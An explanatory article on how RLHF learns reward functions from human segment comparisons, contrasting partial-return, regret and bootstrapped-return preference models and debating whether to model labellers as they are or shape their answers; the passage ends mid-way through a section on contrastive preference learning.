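# Should human feedback be adapted to fit the preference models used in reward learning?

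## How a reward function is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function scores each step, and training adjusts the system's policy (its way of choosing an action in each situation) to increase the total score. This works well when someone can write the reward function in advance, as in many games, but badly when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot express it as a formula.

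Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgements in place of a hand-written reward function. A labeller compares two examples of behaviour and says which is preferable. A learning algorithm then searches for a reward function that would account for the labeller's answers, and the system trains on that function. Some versions skip the explicit reward function and fit the policy directly to the answers.

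The method assumes that labellers have a reward function of their own, which nobody can observe. It also assumes a formula, called the preference model, for how labellers turn that reward function into answers. If the formula is wrong, the method can learn the wrong reward function even from sincere answers.

### The standard procedure

Most later work follows the procedure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Its opening example is a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to write a suitable reward function in terms of the robot's sensors. Other researchers had already studied learning from human ratings and rankings. In 2012 Wilson and colleagues had proposed comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, but they tested the idea with simulated answers instead of real people. Christiano and colleagues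 made the approach work with deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots.

Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The program picks pairs of segments from the resulting behaviour and shows them to a labeller. A segment is a short stretch of behaviour, a sequence of states and actions.
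3. A second neural network, which predicts the reward for each step, trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

In the 2017 experiments, each segment was a video clip of one to two seconds. The labellers were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The program discarded the pairs that labellers could not compare and stored each remaining answer as a triple of the two segments and a label. If the labeller chose one clip, the label put all its weight on that segment. If the labeller called them equally good, the label split the weight evenly.

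Labellers took three to five seconds on average to answer each comparison, and each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. They saw less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that had no ready reward function.

This method is practical largely because people compare short clips. Earlier systems asked them to compare complete runs of a task. With clips, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. However, a clip usually starts in the middle of a task and stops before the end, and the two clips in a pair generally start from different situations. The labeller therefore has to decide how to treat everything that happens outside the clip.

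### From scores to probabilities

Labellers are not perfectly consistent, so a preference model gives a probability for each answer. Write σ₁ and σ₂ for the two segments, σ₁ ≻ σ₂ for "the labeller prefers σ₁", and r for a candidate reward function. Let f(σ) be a number that summarises how good segment σ is when r supplies the rewards. The usual rule is:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r) = exp f(σ₁) / [exp f(σ₁) + exp f(σ₂)]

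Here P is the probability of the answer if r were the labeller's reward function, and exp is the exponential function. Dividing the top and bottom by exp f(σ₁) gives the logistic form:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[f(σ₁) − f(σ₂)]))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 0.5 when the difference is 0, 0.73 when the difference is 1, and 0.95 when the difference is 3.

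This rule is called the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It is a case of the Luce-Shepard choice rule from psychology and economics. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The rule is also standard for language models. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on RLHF that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices with the Bradley-Terry loss.

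Doubling every reward doesn't change the order of the segments but makes the predicted answers more certain, so a learned reward function with large values reflects consistent labellers. In the extreme case, the model is noiseless and the labeller always picks the segment with the higher score.

The plain rule also doesn't account for tired or distracted people, who sometimes choose the obviously worse segment. It implies that mistakes disappear as the gap between segments grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. The adjusted probability is 0.9 × P + 0.05, which stays between 0.05 and 0.95. They did not explain why they chose 10%.

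### Fitting the reward function to the answers

The learner now has a set D of recorded comparisons. Each is a triple (σ₁, σ₂, μ), in which the label μ has two parts, μ₁ and μ₂. If the labeller preferred σ₁, then μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0. If the labeller preferred σ₂, the values swap, and for a tie both are 0.5. The learner chooses the r that makes the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

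loss(r, D) = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁ | r) ]

The sum Σ runs over every comparison in D, and log is the natural logarithm. For a clear choice, only one of the two terms is nonzero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the labeller chose. The comparison adds 0.11 to the loss if that probability was 0.9, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Minimising the loss is the same as finding the reward function that makes the recorded answers most likely.

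A reward network trained on a small dataset can fit chance patterns. To reduce this risk, Christiano and colleagues trained several networks on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their normalised outputs. They also penalised large network weights and held back part of the data to check each network. They asked the labeller to compare the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most, but on some tasks this made the results worse.

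None of this determines what f is. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that the loss is incomplete until someone specifies the preference model. Two learners can use the same answers, logistic rule and loss but learn different reward functions because they summarise a segment differently.

### What might make one segment better than another

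**Partial return** is the usual choice for f. It is the sum of the rewards within the segment. If the segment has n steps and rₜ is the reward at step t, then:

partial return(σ) = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

Christiano and colleagues used this sum, without discounting later rewards. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (August 2026) report in *SP3O*, a paper on learning from segment comparisons, that most of the literature still assumes it. The sum is simple to compute because the learner only adds up the predicted rewards of the steps on screen.

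Comparing segments by their total reward ignores the situation at the beginning and end of each segment. Christiano and colleagues met a mild form of this problem when they replaced the human with a simulated labeller that always chose the clip with more reward. In Atari games where points are rare, both clips often scored zero, and the simulated labeller called a tie even if one player was about to score and the other was not.

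The missing information is the **optimal value** of a state s, written V(s), which is the total reward expected from s onwards if every later action is the best one. A state close to the goal has a high optimal value even if nothing rewarding has happened yet. Once the task has ended, the value is zero because no more reward can follow.

**Regret** uses optimal value to measure the quality of the decisions in a segment. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward expected after taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. The difference V(s) − Q(s, a) is what that single action costs compared with the best one available. Adding these costs over the segment gives:

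regret(σ) = Σ [ V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

A segment's regret is 0 if every action in it is the best one available, and positive otherwise. Because lower regret is better, the preference model sets f(σ) = −regret(σ). Knox and colleagues proposed this model in 2022, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) lists it and partial return as the two mainstream choices.

**Change in expected return** looks at outcomes where regret looks at decisions. It adds the reward gained in the segment to the optimal value of the state where the segment ends, then subtracts the optimal value of the state where it began:

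change in expected return(σ) = partial return(σ) + V(sₙ) − V(s₀)

A positive figure means that things turned out better than expected at the start; a negative one means that they turned out worse.

The last two measures take more computation than partial return. They use optimal values, which depend on the reward function, so the learner has to estimate these values again each time it revises its candidate reward function.

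### When the measures agree

Suppose that transitions are deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Then Q(sₜ, aₜ) is simply rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁), and each step's regret is V(sₜ) − rₜ − V(sₜ₊₁). When these are added up, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is:

regret(σ) = V(s₀) − partial return(σ) − V(sₙ)

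This is the change in expected return with its sign reversed. The two preference models therefore give identical probabilities in any deterministic task.

Regret and the change in expected return can differ when outcomes depend on chance. A lottery ticket is the standard example, which Knox and colleagues also use. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and has a one in a thousand chance of paying 100, and nothing else happens afterwards. Buying it loses 0.9 on average, so the best action is to keep the money. The regret of buying is 0.9 whether the ticket wins or not, because the decision was equally poor in both cases. The change in expected return is +99 for a winning ticket and −1 for a losing one. A labeller who judges decisions would therefore answer differently about a lucky buyer than a labeller who judges results, though both may want the same thing.

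Partial return ranks two segments in the same order as the other two measures, and predicts the same probabilities, under narrower conditions. Transitions must be deterministic, and both segments must start from the same state and run to the end of the task. The starting values are then equal and cancel in the comparison, the final values are both zero, and only the sums of rewards are left. Short clips from the middle of a task rarely meet these conditions.

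### A worked example

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each move, and the task ends when it reaches a goal four moves away. Two moves in the opposite direction is a coin that gives a reward of 1 and can be collected only once. Fetching the coin before going to the goal would take eight moves and return −7. Going straight to the goal returns −4, which is the optimal value of the starting state.

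In segment A the agent takes two moves towards the goal. In segment B it takes two moves away from the goal and picks up the coin.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −1 |
| Moves left to the goal | 2 | 6 |
| Optimal value of the end state | −2 | −6 |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −3 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |

Under partial return, the difference in scores is −2 − (−1) = −1, and the probability that a labeller prefers A is 0.27. Under regret, the difference is 3 − 0 = 3, and the probability is 0.95. The two models therefore predict opposite preferences for the same labeller with the same reward function.

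The disagreement comes from cutting the segments short. If both segments continued to the goal by the shortest route, A's return would be −4 and B's would be −7. Partial return would then also give A a 0.95 probability of being preferred.

Now suppose that labellers really do choose by regret, and that 95 out of 100 prefer A. A learner that assumes partial return has to explain this with a reward function. Let it give every move the same reward and the coin a value c, which it must work out. Both segments contain two moves, so the cost of moving cancels and the probability of "A preferred" depends only on c:

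P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(c))

This is above one half only if c is negative, so the learner can fit a preference for A only by treating the coin as bad. The average loss per comparison is 1.26 at the coin's true value of +1 and 0.69 at zero, and it reaches its minimum of about 0.20 at roughly −3. Although the labellers like coins, their answers have produced a reward function in which picking one up is about as bad as three wasted moves.

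Other comparisons can reduce the error without removing it. In a second layout, two equally short routes lead to the goal, and one of them passes a coin. Labellers who follow regret would choose the coin route with probability 0.73, and partial return makes the same prediction for this pair with c = +1. If the dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds of comparison, no single value of c fits them all, and the loss is lowest at about −0.45. A system trained on that reward function would still choose a route without a coin over an equally short route with one.

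A more flexible reward function would not necessarily solve the learner's problem either. If rewards may depend on location, the learner can explain the preference for A by adding a bonus to the squares near the goal, without changing the coin's reward. But the labellers preferred A because they foresaw the rest of the journey, not because they value being on those squares.

### Changing the model or changing the answers

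The gap between how labellers choose and how the preference model says they choose is a mismatch. There are two ways to close it.

One option is to change the model, for example by replacing partial return with regret. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, instead propose bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards in the segment and the reward the labeller anticipates after it ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) puts this sum into the same logistic rule. The anticipated reward comes from the labeller's own beliefs, which may be mistaken, whereas the regret model assumes that the labeller can tell good decisions from bad ones. Assmus and colleagues raise a similar worry about regret, that labellers may not know the best policy. In their version, labellers only have to estimate how well the policy they are watching would go on to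 perform.

Knox and colleagues show that several of these proposals are closely related. In a deterministic task, a segment's score can be a weighted sum of the optimal value at the start, the partial return, and the optimal value at the end. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give partial return, and weights of −1, 1 and 1 give regret. To model real labellers more closely, researchers can fit the weights to the labellers' answers.

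The other way is to keep the model and change how labellers answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, April 2026) tests interventions that change the labeller's training, the information on the screen, or the wording of the question. The aim is to increase conformance, which is how closely labellers' choices follow the chosen model. In the coin example, a designer who uses partial return might ask labellers to count only what happens within the clip. A labeller who did so would tend to choose B, and the learner would correctly infer that the coin is worth having.

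Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how labellers express their preferences when comparing two segments, not the preferences themselves. Leaving the interface unchanged would not make it neutral, because every interface shapes the preferences it captures, as Lambert observes of the tools companies use to collect such data.

The two approaches can be combined. A designer may also prefer a model for reasons other than how well it fits people, such as how much computation it needs or its identifiability (whether unlimited answers would be enough to recover an equivalent reward function). The question is when a designer should respond to a mismatch by revising the model, when by asking labellers to answer differently, and whether labellers who do so are still reporting what they want.

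## The case for modelling labellers as they are

Modelling labellers as they are avoids the risk that coaching will stop their answers from reflecting what they want. Labellers watch two segments and answer however comes naturally. The researcher then has to find out how they reach their answers and build that into the preference model.

The main argument for this approach is that natural answers contain information which a simpler model wastes. Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the return of the second and the crash in the first hasn't happened yet. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would still prefer the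 second, because they can see the crash coming in the first. If a designer trained labellers to count only what happens on screen, their answers would no longer reflect the coming crash.

People appear to look ahead without prompting. Marklund and Van Roy point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that the reward functions in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments contained anticipated rewards, even though the learner assumed that labellers compared clips by partial return. Labellers had apparently judged the clips partly by what they expected to happen next, and the learner could only represent those expectations as rewards.

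In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) think it is probably easier to learn how people depart from rational choice than to make them choose rationally. Researchers have to improve the model only once, but they would have to train every new labeller.

### A delivery game with known rewards

Knox and colleagues tested these ideas on people in a study that first appeared in 2022 and came out in a journal in 2024. Their subjects were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The task was a delivery game on a grid of ten by ten cells, in which a van moves one cell at a time. The rewards were:

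- +50 for reaching the destination, which ends the game;
- −50 for hitting a sheep, which also ends it;
- −1 for each move on ordinary road and −2 on brick;
- +1 for a cell with a coin and −1 for a cell with a roadblock.

Coins stay on the grid after they are collected, but a coin at most cancels the cost of the move, so driving in circles never produces a net gain. A van that tries to drive into a house or off the grid stays put and still pays for the road. The researchers wanted a game in which people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells. This made the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that labellers can recognise the best decisions.

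Subjects first learned the rewards as sums of money, and their goal was to get the best financial outcome for the van. They drove it on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then played twice on the real map. After this training, each subject compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The training covered the game and its rewards but included no formula for comparing segments.

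Because the researchers had supplied the reward function, they could check each preference model against answers from people whose goal they knew.

They also filtered the subjects heavily. Of 143 people, 58 scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the game, and another 35 at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. Removing these subjects and the "can't tell" answers left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

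The table gives each model's average cross-entropy loss on answers not used to fit it. The last column converts the loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the answers people chose.

| Preference model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Weights fitted to the answers | 0.548 | 0.58 |

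Regret predicted people's preferences better than partial return did, but neither predicted them very well. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since an answer of "same" gives a loss of 0.693 even if the model predicts the tie perfectly. The scores also depend on the mix of pairs, and Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree.

For the last row, the researchers fitted weights on the starting value, the partial return and the final value to people's answers. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the other weights were −0.53 for the starting value and 0.94 for the final value, where regret would require −1 and 1. People therefore gave the final value almost as much weight as the regret model does, but gave the starting value only about half as much. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer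 the segment that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

An allowance for random answers, like the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed, didn't improve any of the models.

### What the policies did

Better predictions are useful only if they lead to better behaviour. To test whether they do, Knox and colleagues split the answers into batches, learned a reward function from each batch under each of the two models, and computed the best policy for each reward function. They scored the policies on a scale from 0, for a van that moves at random, to 1, for the best possible driving, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

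Both models always produced near-optimal policies with about 180 answers or more. With batches of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often, although the difference in average scores was not statistically significant for the smallest batches.

Partial return did much worse with only the first 1,437 answers. Its policy scored −12.7, far below random driving, while the policy from regret scored 0.999. The researchers had collected the remaining answers specifically to help partial return, and some of the new pairs included segments in which the game ended early. When they removed only those pairs from the full dataset, partial return's score fell back to −12.7.

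This failure is weak evidence about how people answer. If both segments contain the same number of moves, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the partial return model's predictions. The data then can't be used to determine whether an extra move is good or bad, and the learned reward may make the van drive around forever. Segments that end early provide the missing information.

The advantage of regret was also hard to detect on new maps. The researchers tested the learned reward functions on 100 other maps with the same rewards and found no significant difference between the two models for any amount of data.

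The study is good evidence that regret describes people's preferences better than partial return does in this game, and some evidence that learning with it takes fewer answers. But about two-thirds of the original subjects failed the filters, and those who remained had just learned the rewards. Labellers on another project may understand their task less well.

### Giving some moments more weight

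Partial return and regret both count every step of a segment equally. They also score a step in the same way whatever happened before it. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, drop both assumptions. People watch a clip in order, so an early event can change how they see a later one, and striking moments influence their judgement more than dull ones. The score of a segment becomes:

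f(σ) = Σ wₜ r̂ₜ

Here r̂ₜ is the reward for step t. It can depend on everything in the segment up to that step. The weight wₜ is the importance of the step, and can depend on the whole segment, including later steps. If all the weights are 1 and each reward depends only on the current state and action, the formula reduces to partial return.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, computes the rewards and weights. It learns both from the comparisons, using the usual cross-entropy loss. The policy then trains on the rewards r̂ₜ alone, because the weights help to explain the labeller's answers by modelling the labeller's attention, which the robot doesn't need to copy.

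Kim and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with comparisons from real people. They used the same answers to train a standard reward model and another model with history-dependent rewards but no importance weights. For reference, they also trained policies on the hand-written reward for each task. These are the average scores, where higher is better:

| Tasks | Hand-written reward | Standard model | History only | Preference Transformer |
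|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Moving objects with an arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The gain is large in the mazes. Most of the gain in hopping and walking comes from a single dataset, on which the standard model averaged 11.6 and Preference Transformer averaged 84.5. With the robot arm, the difference is small, and the standard model did better on one of the four tasks. History alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though the history-only model also used a different kind of network.

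Kim and colleagues report that the weights picked out critical events in the segments, as their account of human judgement predicts. But a more flexible network might fit the answers better for other reasons, and better policies do not prove that the weights match what people noticed.

### Separating goals from beliefs

A labeller who looks ahead may be wrong about what comes next. Marklund and Van Roy argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that bootstrapped return, which uses the labeller's own estimate of future reward, lets a learner separate what people want from what they believe.

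In their example, a robot has to reach a treasure quickly. In segment A, the robot moves left, away from the treasure, and incurs a penalty of 1. In segment B, it moves towards the treasure and incurs a penalty of 2. Two people who both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly can still prefer different segments, because they have different beliefs about the grid. Someone who thinks the left side is a dead end prefers B, while someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers A.

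Suppose the grid does not wrap around, but a labeller believes it does and chooses A. A learner that assumes regret and has the correct map can explain this choice only by assigning reward to the left edge itself. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return fits both the reward function r and the labeller's estimate V of the return after each state, so it can explain the choice with a high V at the left edge and leave r unchanged. The robot then trains on r with the correct map and heads for the treasure.

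The same separation would help in chess. A labeller may usually prefer clips in which a player captures the opponent's queen, but only because they expect the capture to lead to a win. The learner should put the value of capturing the queen into V and the reward for winning into r.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the separation works under two conditions:

1. Some reward function must describe the person's preferences between complete futures.
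2. The person must prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the complete future that they imagine following from it.

The proof also requires the imagined future to settle into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. These conditions allow people to be wrong about the world, as long as they apply their mistaken beliefs consistently.

The experiment in the paper used two simulated labellers on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed the grid wrapped around and therefore valued all four corners. Given enough choices, the learner recovered the same reward function from either labeller. It needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1.

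Bootstrapped return also includes partial return as the special case where V is zero everywhere. A designer who adopts it therefore loses only some efficiency if labellers turn out to count just what is on screen. Bootstrapped return does not help with labellers who choose by regret based on mistaken beliefs. In that case, all three models can learn a reward function that goes against what the labeller wants.

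No human subjects took part, so the evidence that bootstrapped return describes people is indirect. The model ignores the value of the starting state. Subjects in the delivery game gave that value about half the weight that regret requires, so they seem to have been somewhere between the two models. Marklund and Van Roy note that a term for the starting state would be easy to add. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) still uses the model without it.

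### Mistakes that carry information

In 2020, Ze Gong and Yu Zhang directly modelled the errors of people who rate single trajectories. As Marklund and Van Roy summarise it, Gong and Zhang treated a rating as a measure of how far the trajectory departs from what the person thinks is best. They showed that a learner can infer the wrong reward function unless it allows for the person's false beliefs.

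Reddy, Dragan and Levine found something similar for demonstrations in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). They simulated a user who mixed up what each action did. Standard methods could not learn the user's rewards from these demonstrations, but they could once a separate algorithm had inferred the user's beliefs.

Chan and colleagues asked whether people's errors have to hinder reward learning. They simulated people who were short-sighted, overoptimistic, loss-averse, convinced that they could control chance events, or noisy. They had to simulate them because researchers cannot assign a bias to a real person or observe that person's reward function to check the result. In each of 20 small random environments, the learner had to infer from a simulated person's actions which of 64 reward functions that person had.

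When the learner modelled the bias correctly, the person's errors often improved its inference. With 30-step demonstrations, the longest tested, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational person. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

Errors can help reveal preferences because rational people with different goals sometimes do the same thing. In a driving example from the paper, a rational driver merges in the same way whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference. Similarly, if a labeller makes more mistakes when two segments are close in quality, the frequency of those mistakes can show how close the segments are, while error-free choices would show only which one is better.

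But the benefit depends on having the right model. A learner that treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Chan and colleagues also found some evidence that an approximate model is enough. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed noise.

### What behaviour cannot settle

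Chan and colleagues gave their learner the correct type of bias. Outside a simulation, the learner would need a source for this information, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot provide it.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. For example, a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy is compatible with every reward function.

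They give three explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly:

- The person has no preferences and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions they take, and does so.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does the worst thing available.

More observation does not rule out these explanations, because the argument holds even if the observer knows the policy completely. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either, at least by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. The three explanations are close to the simplest possible by this measure, while a realistic account of human biases is long. Reversing both the values and the planner takes very little extra code, so an explanation in which the person wants the exact opposite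 is about as simple as the correct one. However, the measure depends on the programming language, and there is no settled definition of a reasonable one.

In reward learning from comparisons, the preference model takes the place of the planner, and the same ambiguity appears. Suppose one labeller chooses by regret and another chooses by partial return, with a reward for each step equal to the negative of the first labeller's regret for that step. They would give identical answers to every comparison, so no amount of comparison data could distinguish them.

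The confusion is harmless if labellers understand the environment correctly and the system stays in it, because both reward functions then favour the same policies. If labellers are mistaken or the environment changes, the two functions can lead to different behaviour.

This also explains how Knox and colleagues could say that regret fitted better. They had taught their subjects the rewards, so only the preference model was unknown. Preference Transformer does not start from known rewards. Its predictions depend on the rewards multiplied by the weights, and the comparisons do not determine which of the two the robot should pursue. Kim and colleagues decided this when they trained the policy on r̂ₜ alone. Their decision is sensible, but it is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which no observation can supply.

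### How much a designer has to assume

The result applies to every preference model, including partial return. A designer who keeps the standard model also assumes something about how people turn values into answers, and that assumption is probably less accurate. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer a simple model to a rich one, though it does mean that a better fit to the data cannot justify the richer model.

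The assumptions may not need to be very strong. Armstrong and Mindermann note that others have assumed that people are nearly rational apart from noise, or that a learner can study how people plan when their goals are already known. They also observe that people often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. This suggests that humans share some normative assumptions, which researchers could write down. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues explored the middle ground in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), with algorithms that try to learn a demonstrator's bias along with the reward function, though their demonstrators were again simulated.

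There is also evidence that a slightly wrong model does little damage. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) describes simulations in which the learner assumed people behaved optimally apart from some noise, when they were in fact short-sighted or underestimated the chance that a move would go wrong. The error in the inferred rewards was small when their behaviour was close to what the learner assumed.

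How closely the model matched people's behaviour was a better guide to reward error than how closely it matched their beliefs. In one environment, a modest mistake about chance quickly changed people's actions, and the reward error rose with it. A designer should therefore check whether the model predicts what people do, not only whether its assumptions seem roughly right.

Even this check works only for models that start from sensible assumptions about people, because the perverse explanations above predict behaviour perfectly and still get the values wrong.

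The most convincing practical approach is probably the one in the delivery game, which is to teach people a known reward function, measure how they compare segments, and use the result as the preference model elsewhere. The designer then assumes that people compare segments the same way when the goals are their own. That assumption is modest, but the delivery game could not test it, because the researchers set the goal for everyone in it.

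### Different people and the number of answers

Researchers who build a descriptive model also have to specify whom it describes. Knox and colleagues pooled the answers of all 50 subjects, which assumes that one can simply combine different people's preferences. They call this assumption convenient but flawed. They collected no demographic information, so they could not say whom their subjects represented.

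Pooling may also have affected what they learned about the preference model. The weight of −0.53 on the starting state could mean that everyone takes some account of where a segment begins. It could equally mean that some people take full account of it and others ignore it, in which case the fitted model doesn't describe any individual labeller.

A separate model for each person would avoid the problem but require far more data. The delivery study kept about 36 answers per subject. The simulated learner with bootstrapped return needed about 15,000 from a single labeller, for a grid of only 25 cells. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues reported, one person would need between 12 and 21 hours to give that many. The comparison is rough, because Marklund and Van Roy deliberately made their problem hard and learned a separate reward and value for every cell, whereas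 the rewards in the delivery study could be described with only six numbers. Still, beliefs differ from person to person, so other people's answers cannot easily be used to fit a model that includes them.

Learning with the regret model takes fewer answers from labellers but more computation. Even in their small game, Knox and colleagues approximated the optimal values to keep the computation manageable. Training was slower than with partial return, and the loss sometimes jumped after reaching a low value, so they kept the best reward function found during training.

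Marklund and Van Roy found that one way to reduce the amount of data needed is to compare segments that end in the same state. The labeller's expectations about the future are then the same for both segments and cancel out. In their simulations this made learning faster, especially when those expectations were large compared with the rewards. Labellers can still answer naturally, because the researcher changes only which pairs they see. The value of the starting state would not cancel, though, unless both segments also started in the same state.

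## The case for shaping feedback to fit the model

Even a good descriptive model leaves some answers unexplained. In the delivery game, a model with weights fitted to people's answers still predicted those answers only modestly well, and Knox and colleagues expect people to deviate from any simple model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to differences between individuals and to confounding factors that are hard to model. A designer can keep refining the model or ask labellers to answer in the way it already describes.

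Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that shaping could narrow this gap whichever model the designer has chosen. They also argue that shaping could be useful even if there were no gap, because a model that perfectly describes how people answer might still be a poor basis for learning. Another model might need less computation or fewer labels, or come with a guarantee about what the learner can recover.

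Shaping is meant to change only the answers, not the reward function behind them.

### One reward function, more than one honest answer

In the lottery example, the same labeller could choose the person who bought a winning ticket when asked which clip turned out better, but the person who kept their money when asked which clip shows the better decision. Both answers would be sincere, and the labeller's view of money would not have changed.

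Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that researchers could deliberately collect judgements of both outcomes and decisions. In the case of a lottery ticket, judgements of outcomes show that winning is better than losing, and judgements of decisions show that the ticket was not worth buying. Together they contain more information than either alone.

A clear instruction could also make different people's answers easier to combine. Labellers asked "Which do you prefer?" must each decide whether to judge the outcome, the decision or only what is on the screen. If some people in the delivery game fully considered the starting state and others ignored it, a shared instruction might have removed that difference.

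Shaping may also help with the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, that designers cannot infer from behaviour alone how people turn their values into choices. Instructions to labellers give designers a separate reason to expect a particular preference model. Designers still have to assume that labellers follow the instructions when their goals are unknown, but they can check whether labellers follow them on a task with known rewards.

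### Why regret takes more computation

The amount of computation regret requires is the clearest reason to choose a preference model on grounds other than accuracy. Partial return is only a sum of a segment's rewards, but regret depends on optimal values, which depend on what the best policy would do after the segment ends. To find them, the learner has to solve the whole task for each candidate reward function.

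A learner that calculates regret exactly and revises its reward function 1,000 times has to solve 1,000 planning problems. With partial return, it can learn the reward function first and then plan once. Planning is quick on a grid of 100 cells, but for a robot that sees through a camera, solving a single planning problem can take a full run of reinforcement learning.

Knox and colleagues accept that this is a challenge, but they don't think it justifies staying with partial return. They compare the challenge to one in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. Early methods there also had to solve the task again in each round of learning, and later research made great progress in reducing that burden.

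### Storing plans in advance

Knox and colleagues reduced the cost with a technique called successor features. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = w · φ. Here φ counts things such as moves and coins, and w contains the value of each, which the learner has to find. The method works as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers generate random reward functions and compute the best policy for each one.
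2. For each policy, they calculate how much of each feature it can expect to collect from every state onwards. These totals are the policy's successor features.
3. During training, the learner multiplies the totals by the current w. This gives the return of every stored policy, and the highest return serves as an estimate of the optimal value.

In practice, they replaced the highest return with an average weighted towards the best policies, so that the estimate would change smoothly with w.

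In the earlier coin example, one stored policy might go straight to the goal in four moves, while another might fetch the coin first and take eight. If each move is worth −1 and the coin is worth 1, the returns are −4 and −7, so the estimated optimal value is −4. If the learner then tries a value of 5 for the coin, the returns become −4 and −3, and the estimate switches to the coin route's −3 without any new planning.

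The estimate is only as good as the stored policies. If the learner tried a positive reward for each move, the best policy would be to wander forever, but both stored policies end at the goal, so the estimate would be too low. Knox and colleagues warn that suitable policies may be hard to choose for complex tasks. Suitable features may also be hard to find for such tasks, whereas the delivery game needed only six. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) calls such methods brittle and unsuitable for anything much more complex than a simple grid.

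### Learning the policy directly

Contrastive preference learning keeps the regret model but doesn't compute optimal values. It relies on a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. Under this objective, the best policy π* takes an action less often the more regret the action carries:

π*(a | s) = exp(−regret(s, a) / α)

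The number α sets the size of the bonus, and regret is measured against optimal values that include it. Taking logarithms gives −regret(s, a) = α log π*(a | s). The regret model scores a segment by its total regret with the sign reversed, so the learner can use the policy's own probabilities instead:

f(σ) = Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ)

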